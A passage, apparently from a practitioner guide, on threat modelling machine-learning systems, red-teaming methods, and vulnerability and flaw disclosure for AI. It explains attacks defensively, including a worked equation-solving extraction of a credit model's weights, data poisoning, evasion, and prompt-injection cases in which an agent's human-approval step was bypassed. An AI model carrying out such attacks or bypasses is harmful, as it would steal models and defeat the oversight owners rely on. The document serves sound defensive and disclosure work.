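4. Everyone writes down attacks alone for five minutes, so that quiet people contribute too, and the group then goes through the drawing arrow by arrow (35 minutes). Many analysts will use STRIDE, a list of six categories from Microsoft: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access you shouldn't have). In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security blogger recommends finding at least one threat in each category for everything worth protecting. STRIDE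 may not be enough for a model. Shostack (2020), in *Threat Modeling Thursday*, would not expect it to lead analysts to evasion attacks unless they had special training, so the engineers should go through the same arrows with a published list such as ATLAS. They can also correct the analyst's guesses about how hard an attack is. The analyst, in turn, can object when engineers assume that nobody would bother.

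5. The group picks up to five attacks and gives each one an owner, a next step and a date (20 minutes). These go into the ticket system that the teams already use. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, asked seven developers what would make threat modelling fit into their work, and the answers included templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to their tickets. Questions that nobody in the room could answer get an owner as well.

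### NVIDIA's framework and its tabletop scenarios

NVIDIA has published the framework its AI red team uses, and invites other organisations to adapt it. The team includes data scientists and offensive security staff, who test systems by attacking them. The framework is a diagram with a place for every finding, so someone who discovers a problem can show which part of the system it affects and who needs to know.

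The top level consists of three kinds of risk. Technical risk is the risk that a weakness lets someone compromise a system or process. Reputational risk is the risk that the model's performance or behaviour reflects badly on the organisation, and compliance risk is the risk that the system breaks a rule, for which the company may be fined. One event can involve all three, for example when a technical weakness leads to a data breach that the company must report by law and that damages its reputation.

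The bottom level lists the eight phases of a model's life: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end of life. The phases depend on each other, so an attacker who compromises one can probably affect others. Four assessment phases are between the risks and the life cycle, and NVIDIA matches them to different specialists.

| Assessment phase | What the testers look for | Who is likely to have the skills |
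|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | What an attacker could find out about the system | Existing offensive security teams |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary weaknesses in software and servers | Existing offensive security teams |
| Model vulnerabilities | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and similar attacks | Machine-learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Harmful uses, bias, and models that don't fit the place where they run | Responsible-AI teams |

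NVIDIA prefers to have these people on the same team or on neighbouring ones, though an organisation could give each phase to a different department. It calls the gain in learning and effectiveness "undeniable", and mentions that its security staff now appear on academic papers and its data scientists get credit for CVEs. The papers and CVEs are good evidence that the two groups learned from each other, but they don't show whether the groups found more problems than separate teams would have.

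The worksheet is the same diagram with blank spaces for the organisation's own technology, its internal network and the internet. A group can fill in each tool it uses and the network that tool runs on, then ask which attacks would apply. For example, a notebook server listed under "internet" instead of "internal network" needs attention before anyone discusses sophisticated attacks on the model.

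NVIDIA also suggests seven scenarios for tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. In one, someone has left a storage area containing production models open to the public, and an outsider has changed some of the files.

The security team can close the storage area and find out from the logs which files changed and when. But the logs won't show what a changed model does differently. The engineers have to compare it with a clean copy, if they kept one, and work out which services have loaded it since. Before the engineers open the file, the security team should warn them that models saved in pickle, a common Python format, can run code when someone loads them. An engineer who inspects the model on a work laptop could give the attacker access to it. NVIDIA's example of a longer-term control is to allow pickle files only in development and convert production models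 to a safer format. The security team can enforce that rule, but the engineers have to convert the models.

In another scenario, monitoring software detects someone sending a well-known dataset to a running model. It can do this only because somebody who knew the dataset configured it to look for that data. The analyst may see only a valid account and well-formed queries. An engineer who recognises the dataset can suggest explanations, such as a customer checking the model's accuracy before buying more access, or someone collecting its answers to train a copy. The analyst can check who holds the account, whether related accounts are doing the same, and how fast the queries arrive. Someone from the business then has to decide whether the contract allows this use.

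Most of the seven scenarios need more than one team in this way, because the evidence is in one team's logs and interpreting it requires another team's knowledge. The scenario closest to a single team's job involves a web server that someone put on the internet with debugging turned on. But the server hosted a model that handled protected health records, so the company's compliance staff would have to find out whether any had leaked.

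### Other methods for mixed groups

NVIDIA's framework is good for organising findings, but it gives a group few questions to start a conversation with. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) has more. It is meant to let security engineers and data scientists hold structured conversations without learning each other's jobs. One part contains questions for both groups, such as how they would know if someone had tampered with their data, and whether the model returns raw confidence scores that a caller could record. The other part, mainly for data scientists, describes eleven attacks and compares them to problems security staff already know. For instance, a backdoored model from an outside supplier resembles a compromised software update. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI*, which also covers agents, still refers readers to the 2019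 document.

Marshall and colleagues classify membership inference as a privacy issue and leave the response to privacy staff, so a group that expects this attack should invite someone from the privacy team. Otherwise, the group's findings may go to people who have never seen its diagram of the system.

Shostack, who created a popular threat-modelling card game, objects that the document's focus on reviews implies that a security adviser gets involved just before launch. Shostack would ask the questions earlier and in the future tense, changing "how would you know?" to "how will you know?". This is an easy improvement, since at that stage a team can still change where its data will come from.

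McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning offer a longer list. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and describes 78 risks. Some of these, such as overfitting and results that nobody can reproduce, need no attacker, so engineers will recognise problems from their own work. But Shostack (2020), in *Threat Model Thursday*, found the categories overlapping and was unclear how to use the list in a meeting. Shostack suspected it would work best for people who already specialise in machine-learning security. If so, it is more useful for preparation. An analyst can compare the group's drawing with the nine components and see what is missing.

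*Elevation of MLsec* (Sørensen, 2024) turns the Berryville risks into a deck of 52 cards for three to six players. The deck has 48 risk cards, four wildcards, and suits for the dataset, input, model and output. OWASP promotes it alongside its own card game, Cornucopia. Sørensen tested the deck on 39 university students, who played for an hour in groups of seven or eight, more than the game is meant for. Of the 26 who gave feedback, six found the game instructive and six said the rules had not been explained well enough. The cards describe risks but no fixes, and Sørensen notes that students' reactions may not carry over to practitioners.

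There is better evidence on Elevation of Privilege, the game by Shostack that Sørensen adapted. *Understanding challenges to adoption of the Microsoft Elevation of Privilege game* (Tøndel, Oyetoyan and colleagues, 2018) studied several development projects at a university. The game helped people discuss and learn about security but seems to have had little effect on the software they built. Players also found that it took a lot of time and the hints on the cards weren't always relevant. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog recommends playing only a couple of rounds, working on the findings, and then playing again. That probably helps with the time and may also get more of the findings fixed.

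### What happened when people tried these methods

None of the studies compares a mixed group with separate ones. The closest is von der Assen and colleagues' test of ThreatFinderAI, a tool that suggests threats based on a diagram. Two cybersecurity experts, an AI security expert and a data scientist together drew a diagram of a health-data platform and found 44 threats by hand. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool on the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including that group's two data scientists and a pharmacist, had found every relevant threat.

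This is encouraging for a company that has few security staff, but the tool's catalogue of 96 threats already included all 44, and picking threats from a list is easier than thinking of them unprompted. The users still had to discard the threats that did not apply. Messas's sAIfe also supplies ready-made suggestions. In its main case study, all 45 of the fixes listed for the server, the database and the model applied to the system, though some were duplicates. Such a list is thorough, but it doesn't help a team decide what to do first.

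A catalogue can also have gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods, including ThreatFinderAI, to a company's system that uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's 2025 top ten for language models. None of the methods found supply-chain vulnerabilities, although the company rented its language models from an outside provider, and none covered excessive agency or improper output handling. One did not even include prompt injection. The seven developers in the study preferred ThreatFinderAI, but they judged from a written report and had not used any of the methods themselves.

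For a first session, a group probably does best with a blank whiteboard, Marshall and colleagues' questions in the future tense, and whichever list of attacks it has already chosen. At the end, the group can check the list again for anything it missed. The cards are better suited to training.

### A credit-scoring model from drawing to owners

The hypothetical bank from the previous section plans to let business clients query its credit model. A month before launch, the lead engineer, a data engineer, the data manager, a security analyst and the head of lending meet for two hours. Their drawing has seven points.

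| Point | Who can write | Who can read | What the group notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's customer records | Branch staff, and customers through forms | Data team | Nobody verifies some fields, such as years at an address |
| Repayment reports | Clients, every month | Data team | The bank will retrain the model on these without checking them |
| Purchased data | An outside supplier | Data team | Nobody in the room knows where the supplier gets it |
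| Training set | Data engineer | All engineers | Copies exist in several notebooks |
| Model file | All engineers | All engineers | Anyone with an engineer's password could replace it |
| Query interface | Clients | Clients, who see an exact score | There is no limit on queries |
| Query log | The interface | Security team | It counts queries but doesn't record their contents |

The analyst first lists a stolen password and an attack that floods the interface with traffic. The head of lending adds a broker who earns commission on approved loans, and the lead engineer adds a client who wants a free copy of the model. The analyst proposes a limit of 1,000 queries a day to prevent copying.

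The engineer explains why this won't work. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of its 20 inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability *p* that the applicant will repay. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{20}x_{20}$$

The client chose the inputs, so the only unknowns are the 20 weights and the constant. Each answer gives one equation in those 21 unknowns, and 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

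With only two inputs, the calculation fits on the whiteboard. Suppose the inputs are income, in units of 10,000, and the number of missed payments.

1. An applicant with an income of 20,000 and no missed payments scores 73.1%. The left side of the equation is ln(0.731 ÷ 0.269), or about 1.0.
2. With an income of 30,000 the score is 81.8%, which gives about 1.5. Each extra 10,000 of income therefore adds 0.5.
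3. With an income of 20,000 and one missed payment the score is 50%, which gives 0. A missed payment therefore subtracts 1.
4. The constant is 1.0 − (2 × 0.5) = 0, and the client has the whole model after three queries.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this equation-solving attack and demonstrated model extraction on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. They found that attacks are less effective, though still potentially harmful, when the service returns only a category. The engineer therefore suggests returning one of five score bands. A client would then have to search for the boundaries between bands, which takes many more queries, so the analyst's limit would become useful. The analyst adds that the limit should apply to each company, because a client could open several accounts. The head of lending has to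 agree to the bands, since some clients will want exact scores.

By the end of the meeting, the group has a list of five threats.

| Threat | How it would happen | Owner | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client copies the model | The client works out the weights from exact scores | Lead engineer | Return score bands, then measure how many queries a copy takes |
| A client learns whose records the model trained on | The client queries named people and looks for unusually confident answers | Data manager | Have the engineers test for this, and take the result to legal staff |
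| A client poisons the next version | The client sends false repayment reports, so that the model favours certain borrowers | Data engineer | Compare a sample of reports with bank statements before retraining |
| A broker gets bad loans approved | The broker changes unverified fields until the score improves | Head of lending | Require proof for the fields that affect the score most |
| An intruder replaces the model | The intruder steals an engineer's password and overwrites the file | Security analyst | Restrict who can replace the file, and check it against an approved copy |

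The list isn't in order of importance, because the group hasn't yet estimated likelihood or cost. Score bands would also help against the broker, who could no longer see small improvements, and against the client looking for confident answers. The analyst also arranges to log the contents of queries, because without them nobody could recognise any of the three attacks that use the interface. The data manager has two weeks to ask the supplier where its data come from.

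### How sessions go wrong

Drawing only the model, as a box with one arrow going in and another coming out, can quickly spoil a session. With such a drawing, the bank would have missed the false repayment reports. A narrow drawing can also make an attack look easier than it is. Shostack discusses an example from another Microsoft document, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads a normal scan as abnormal. Microsoft's staff wrote that the attacker needs no special privileges. But when Shostack sketched the rest of the system, he found that the attacker would need permission to put the altered image back into the hospital's records.

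Security staff may fill the list of threats with stolen passwords, unpatched servers and floods of traffic. These threats are real, but if every one would also apply to a payroll system, the group hasn't discussed the model yet. The engineers can turn the discussion to the model by asking what each person with a valid account could do. Sometimes the engineers instead fill the session with subtle attacks, and nobody mentions the notebook that has no password.

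If nobody knows where the data came from, the group should label the source "unknown" on the drawing instead of "internal", assume that outsiders can write to it, and assign someone to find out. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking whether the team could trace a bad record back to the point where it entered the dataset. A team that can't may also be unable to remove poisoned data after an attack.

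Finally, many groups never look at the result again. A calendar reminder is easy to ignore, so the release checklist should include a question about whether the model has gained a new data source, kind of user or tool since the last drawing. If it has, an engineer and an analyst can update the drawing in half an hour and discuss only the arrows that changed. They should look at the old tickets first. If all five are still open, time to work on them would help the teams more than another list.

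## Ranking and reporting problems on one scale

Security teams and machine-learning engineers will often rank the problems found in a threat-modelling session differently. The security team looks at how bad an attack could be and how easy it is, while the engineers look at how often the model fails and how much a defence would reduce its accuracy. Converting both sets of concerns into money makes it easier to see what they disagree about.

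### Severity scores and failure rates

Security teams usually score a vulnerability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easy the attack is (for example, whether it works over the internet or needs a password) with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability in a reasonable worst case. It doesn't include how often anyone tries the attack.

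In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) tried using CVSS to score a weakness that affects a whole family of models. Several of them worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports. The weakness was evasion of classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. An attacker may be able to do this over a network, without an account or any help from a user, and in a reasonable worst case a self-driving car crashes. The score was 10.0, the maximum. A spam filter trained the same way would get the same score, although its failure would only let junk mail through. Spring and colleagues thought the 10.0 was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault.

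Failure rates can mislead too. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 loan applications a month, 50 of them from fraudsters who evade its model 30% of the time. The model wrongly approves 15 applications, an error rate of 0.15%. A defence cuts the evasion rate to 10% but wrongly refuses about 20 good applicants. Fraudsters now cause five errors instead of 15, but total errors rise to about 25, so an engineer judged on accuracy would conclude that the defence makes the model worse. A security analyst would want it installed immediately, because anyone can try the attack from a web form.

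### The same problem in money

Each successful fraudster costs the lender £4,000, and each good applicant it refuses costs £300 in lost profit.

| Per month | 50 fraudsters | 5 fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses without the defence | £60,000 | £6,000 |
| Fraud losses with the defence | £20,000 | £2,000 |
| Saving | £40,000 | £4,000 |
| Cost of refusing 20 good applicants | £6,000 | £6,000 |
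| Net result | £34,000 gain | £2,000 loss |

The defence is clearly worth having with 50 fraudsters and not with five. The two groups could agree on every other figure and still reach opposite conclusions, because the real disagreement is about how often attacks happen. In general,

$$\text{monthly gain}=N(e_0-e_1)L-Rc$$

where *N* is the number of fraudsters, *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the evasion rates without and with the defence, *L* is the loss per successful fraudster, *R* is the number of good applicants refused, and *c* is the cost of refusing each one. The gain is zero when *N* = 6,000 ÷ (0.2 × 4,000) = 7.5. The groups therefore don't have to agree on the number of fraudsters, only on whether there are at least eight. If the defence also takes £10,000 a month of staff time to run, the break-even point rises to 20.

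The term "threat model" can cause confusion because the two groups use it differently. Spring and colleagues explain that researchers who study attacks on models use it for an assumption about what the attacker can do, often one that keeps the mathematics manageable. Security staff use it for the result of investigating what attackers can do or have done. An engineer who reports that "30% of attacks succeed under our threat model" may have no evidence that attacks are happening.

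The lender can get some evidence by running the defence for a month without letting it refuse anyone. Staff then investigate every application that the current model approves but the defence would refuse. Staff should find about ten fraudsters among 30 such applications if 50 fraudsters applied, or about one among 21 if five applied. This works much better than random checks, since 1,000 random applications would include only one or two successful fraudsters even if 50 had applied.

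Some problems don't need a calculation. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a vulnerability is exploitable than it would take to fix it. When a fix takes an hour and doesn't affect accuracy, the team should just make it.

### Where the estimates break down

Fraudsters share methods that work, so five this month could be 50 next month. They may also find a way around the defence. The lender can calculate how high the evasion rate could rise before the defence stops paying for itself. With 50 fraudsters, the rate would have to climb back to 27%, so the decision is fairly safe, but with ten it would only have to reach 15%.

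Past losses are also an unreliable guide. A successful fraudster may look like an ordinary customer who stopped paying, so the lender's records probably undercount fraud.

Estimates are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose a leak of customer data would cost £20 million, and the groups think its yearly probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is between £2,000 and £200,000 a year, which is too wide a range for them to decide whether to spend £50,000 on a defence. It would be more useful to ask whoever decides on risks whether the company could survive the leak.

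Finally, the £300 covers only the lender's loss, while a refused applicant may lose a home. If most of the 20 applicants belong to one ethnic group, the defence may also be illegal, however much fraud it prevents. The lender should set limits on these harms before anyone calculates savings.

### How software vulnerabilities get their numbers

When a weakness affects other organisations, someone has to tell them about it. For ordinary software, there is an established procedure:

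1. A researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor.
2. The vendor gets time to prepare a fix before the researcher publishes. Ninety days is common, but AI now helps people find vulnerabilities faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company was cutting its 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 for others.
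3. A CVE numbering authority assigns a number and publishes a record. These authorities are organisations, including many vendors, that the CVE Program has authorised to do this.
4. The record gets further details. According to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database has a standard product name, a CVSS score and a type of weakness from a list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).
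5. Customers' scanning software looks up the versions they run. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, for example, can match it to CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an update.

A CVE number identifies a reported vulnerability, but doesn't show that it is urgent, or even real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They had reached the US government's database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

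### Why models fit this system badly

A software bug is usually either present or absent, whereas everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that telling a vendor about one message its spam filter missed is of little use, but a repeatable way past the filter, such as adding four office words to a message, is worth reporting. Many cases fall in between, and someone has to judge whether they exceed the model's normal error rate.

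A fix to a model is also harder to verify. Retraining may make an attack less likely to succeed without preventing it entirely. Vendors often run models on their own servers and change them without showing users a version number, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce an earlier failure. Spring and colleagues expected that scanners would not detect which products contained a model trained by a vulnerable method, so a CVE for the method might have no practical effect.

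Spring and colleagues also suggest treating an acceptable error rate as a security policy, which would connect failure rates with vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center defines a vulnerability as conditions that let someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. If the lender's policy is that at most 10% of fraud attempts may succeed, a trick that works 30% of the time is a vulnerability, even though nobody expected the model to catch every fraudster. Spring and colleagues warn that security analysts may find policies based on probabilities hard to reason about.

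Researchers who study attacks on models tend to publish without warning anyone, while most security researchers first give the vendor time to fix the problem. If a company's engineers publish research, they should agree with its security team on how much notice to give.

### Should a model get a CVE number?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, argues that an AI model should almost never get its own CVE number. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in nearly every case, because evasion and extraction exploit a model that is working as designed. It compares this to a website that passes an attacker's commands to its database,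 where the fault is in the website. The one exception is weights that someone has deliberately backdoored, because users can look for that file and remove it.

This works well for the hypothetical bank whose clients could copy its credit model, because the fix was to change the interface to return score bands. It works less well for the lender, which has to accept applications from strangers and may need to retrain its model to stop the fraud. NVIDIA's first test is also very hard for a model to fail, since a model that approves a fraudster is still doing what its training made it do. The second test is more useful, because a CVE doesn't help anyone if its only content is that models can be fooled.

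Sinha and colleagues propose treating each unpatchable weakness as a class and its specific implementations as separate vulnerabilities, much as CWE lists types of weakness and CVE lists cases. Prompt injection is already recorded this way. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for the class, lists a case in the software-development platform GitLab, where an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue. The record gives the affected versions, so customers can tell whether they need to update. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists another case, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves code before an agent runs it. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixes this. Both products can be protected from these particular attacks even though prompt injection in general remains unsolved.

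NVIDIA would probably accept both of these CVEs, since the faults were in applications. The two approaches differ more over a weakness in the model itself, such as a particular sticker that reliably fools one unpoisoned image classifier. NVIDIA would call this a statistical property of the model, but Sinha and colleagues' approach leaves room for a separate entry. Several of Spring's colleagues also preferred to list evasion as a class, although the paper concluded that the CVE rules of the time allowed a CVE number for it.

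Sinha and colleagues add that unpatchable weaknesses may need longer disclosure periods and coordination with more organisations, especially when the model's weights are public. This conflicts with the move towards shorter deadlines. Thirty days may be enough to patch a library, but it is a short time in which to retrain and retest a model.

### A separate process for AI flaws

Many unwanted behaviours are not vulnerabilities. A hiring model biased against one group may harm people without any attacker, and the CVE system does not cover this kind of problem. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a separate process for flaws, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

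The developer first publishes a model card, a document that describes what the model is for, how well it should perform and which weaknesses the developer doesn't plan to fix. For example, the card for a malware detector might promise to miss no more than 10% of malicious files. Someone who finds a flaw submits inputs, the model's outputs and an explanation of how the outputs contradict the card. The developer can accept or reject the report, for instance because the reporter picked unrepresentative examples. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter. The second Generative Red Team event, in 2024, tested a process like this.

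The weakness is that a developer can avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people rely on it, even if the developer never intended it. The definition in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to avoid. It covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

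Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter had reached it. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models usually had to report it to each company separately. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, following earlier work by an overlapping group in 2025. It asks whether harm has happened and whether someone could misuse the flaw deliberately, then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. The reporter can send the result to several developers, security agencies and databases at once, or download it without sending it. The form doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. It directs people to the appropriate authorities instead.

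*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that forward reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model. Sinha and colleagues oppose separate centres for AI, because attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software around it. A compromise is to use one form for all reports and let the answers determine who receives each one, which is roughly what FLARE-AI does.

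### What organisations had adopted by late 2026

Practice so far is closest to NVIDIA's position. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), a working group had drafted a playbook by October 2025 on when AI products should get CVEs, and emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not models. The CVE Program does not seem to have published a final version. Its July 2026 forum on AI tools that find vulnerabilities ended without a clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

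Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those that involve adversarial AI. These counts can't show how common weaknesses in models are, because many of these weaknesses never get a CVE number. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, a security vendor's post, describes seven issues in ChatGPT that might have leaked personal data, and says that prompt injections like these typically don't get CVEs. This may be partly because only OpenAI can change ChatGPT, whereas some of GitLab's customers have to install updates themselves and so need a number.

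The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot, described in *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, that would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities their systems find. The pilot covers bugs in software, so it won't settle what to do about flaws in models, but its requirements are useful for any report. Companies must provide evidence others can reproduce, have a person check it, and consider whether the problem would matter in a realistic installation.

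Separate reporting for AI flaws is at an earlier stage. FLARE-AI had a working demonstration by June 2026, and several organisations had committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers helped improve the form by trying early versions on flaws they had already found. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### A report that both groups can act on

Longpre and colleagues found that people who report flaws want short forms, while those who receive the reports want more detail. Inside a company, the person who finds the flaw can fill in the first six rows below, and the model's owner can add the rest. The example again uses the invented lender.

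| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System, version and route | Credit model 14, through the online form | Engineers can load the same model, and analysts can find the right logs |
| Expected and actual behaviour | At most 10% of fraud attempts should succeed; a false employer gets more through | Both groups can see which policy the model broke |
| Exact inputs and outputs | 50 test applications and the model's decisions | Engineers can repeat the test |
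| Successes and attempts | 15 of 50 | Engineers can tell a weakness from ordinary error |
| Access needed | None, since anyone can apply | Analysts can judge who could do it |
| Who already knows | The tester and one supplier; not public | Analysts can decide how fast to act and whom to warn |
| Evidence of real use | Two recent defaults fit the pattern | Both groups can estimate how often it happens |
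| Loss, and who bears it | £4,000 per loan, borne by the lender | The head of lending can compare it with other problems |
| Possible defence and its cost | Stricter checks cut evasion to 10% but refuse 20 good applicants | The head of lending can decide whether it is worth it |
| Owner and next test | Lead engineer; after the next retraining | Someone remains responsible if there is no complete fix |

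Reports can easily leave out the number of attempts. Fifteen approved applications could come from 50 attempts or from 5,000, and only 15 out of 50 would be alarming. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of 15 or more successes in 50 attempts would be less than 1 in 10,000.

In its own records, a company can follow Sinha and colleagues and keep one permanent entry for each unpatchable weakness, such as "evasion of the credit model", with specific tricks listed under it. The team can close the entry for a trick once a defence works, but the permanent entry stays open and records the risk the head of lending has accepted. Engineers should also keep the inputs from every closed report and rerun them whenever they retrain the model because, as Cattell and colleagues note, a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

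## Testing AI systems as a mixed team

A threat model is partly guesswork until somebody tests it by attacking the system. Security teams and machine-learning engineers both call this red teaming, but they often mean different tests. A company that orders a red-team test without saying which kind may get one that covers only part of the system.

### How "red team" came to mean two things

In the early 19th century, Prussian officers rehearsed battles on a tabletop, with blue pieces for their own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces the term from these exercises to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was formally using the term by the 1960s. After intelligence failures in the early 2000s, the US Army opened a school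 at Fort Leavenworth that trains officers to challenge their own side's assumptions, so red teaming came to include criticizing plans as well as playing the enemy.

The National Security Agency brought red teaming to computer security in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who played attackers against classified systems. Later red teams also tried phishing and physical break-ins. A blue team defended the system, so an exercise could show whether anyone noticed an attack as well as whether it worked.

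Some companies had AI red teams before ChatGPT, but the term spread quickly after its release. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it to include searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Many people came to use the term for typing prompts into a language model to see whether it would produce something bad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this is closer to stress testing than to a security exercise, and that it leaves out every AI system that isn't a language model. Nobody could test the bank's credit model this way, because it doesn't take prompts.

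As red teaming spread to AI, it largely lost both the blue team and the habit of questioning the plan. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes bringing back that habit, starting before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. Those questions are worth asking, but a company that calls every critical discussion red teaming will find it even harder to say what it has tested.

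Feffer and colleagues examined six public cases of AI red teaming and found no agreement on its goals or methods. Testers with limited time sometimes kept testing one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested. Examples of harmful behaviour became public in only half the cases.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes two kinds of red teaming. Security red teaming looks for ways to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, and needs people with a security background. Content red teaming looks for unwanted output, such as bigotry, dangerous instructions or promises made on the company's behalf, and needs help from ethics or legal staff. NVIDIA advises people to specify which kind they mean, since different audiences assume different things.

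### Two sets of papers with almost no overlap

Sinha and colleagues base their argument about red teams partly on *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a 2025 review that six of the seven had worked on. It compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did.

The AI papers left out four stages that appear in the cyber papers. None reported pre-engagement, in which the testers and the system's owner agree on goals and rules. None reported scanning for machines and services that an attacker could reach, analysing those for vulnerabilities, or exploiting ordinary software.

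Part of this split comes from how the papers were sorted, since a paper about red teaming AI will nearly always attack a model. Papers are also a poor guide to what companies do, because a researcher who tests a model on a university computer has no owner to negotiate with and no network to scan. The review is good evidence that the two research communities write about different jobs, but it doesn't show that companies never test both parts of a system, and at least two large companies do.

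### Should the two kinds of red team merge?

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a speciality within cyber red teaming, which has already expanded to cover cloud services and internet-connected devices. Cyber red teams work under written rules of engagement and have methods for imitating realistic attackers and well-maintained tools. Most tools for attacking models are research code that often goes without regular maintenance. Security's disclosure procedures would also help. Sinha and colleagues describe a weakness that let people extract a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented.

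CISA, the US cyber security agency, takes a similar view. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats AI red teaming as one part of software testing, a field with more than forty years of experience, and warns AI specialists against "reinventing the wheel".

The opposing argument is that AI is fundamentally different from software and needs its own disclosure centres, bug bounties and test methods. On this view, security procedures would impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues cite Julie Peterson's article *AI Red Teaming* (2025) for this objection. Peterson argues that models behave unpredictably and absorb biases that standard tests have trouble detecting. She was a product marketing manager at TrojAI, an AI security company, which has an interest in AI security being a separate product. CSET, which has no product to sell, makes the related point that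 prompt-based tests and traditional red teaming need different environments and expertise, and that neither can replace the other.

Sinha and colleagues argue, as they do about separate disclosure centres, that attackers don't care which part of a system is weak. They add that secure components can combine into an insecure system. Good controls can also make a system secure even if the model inside it is not.

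This reply is convincing when there is an attacker, but weaker when harm occurs without one. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about debt and gets ruinous advice isn't an adversary, and testers who start by imagining adversaries may never ask that question. Sinha and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that red teams consult psychologists, chemists or other experts when a test covers such harms.

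Their argument also doesn't justify a full merger. It shows that somebody should test the model and the software around it together, but people from two departments can do that if they share a plan and a report. Most companies should probably try a few joint tests before changing their organisation chart.

### Mixed teams at NVIDIA and Google

NVIDIA's AI red team mixes offensive security staff with data scientists. The company also has a red team for language models. Both teams check models and infrastructure before release, and NVIDIA postpones the release if a model doesn't perform as expected.

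Successful attacks go into garak, NVIDIA's free testing tool, so developers can check other models for the same weakness. NVIDIA warns that a perfect score on known attacks doesn't show that a model is secure, because its developers may have trained it on those prompts. A low score still means the model has weaknesses.

*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes an AI Red Team with specialist knowledge of models that regularly works with Google's separate, traditional red team. Some attacks on AI first require access to an internal system, and the two teams may work together to gain that access so the AI specialists can carry out the attack. The AI Red Team also draws on Google's threat intelligence staff, research from Google DeepMind, and a separate group that tests for abusive content.

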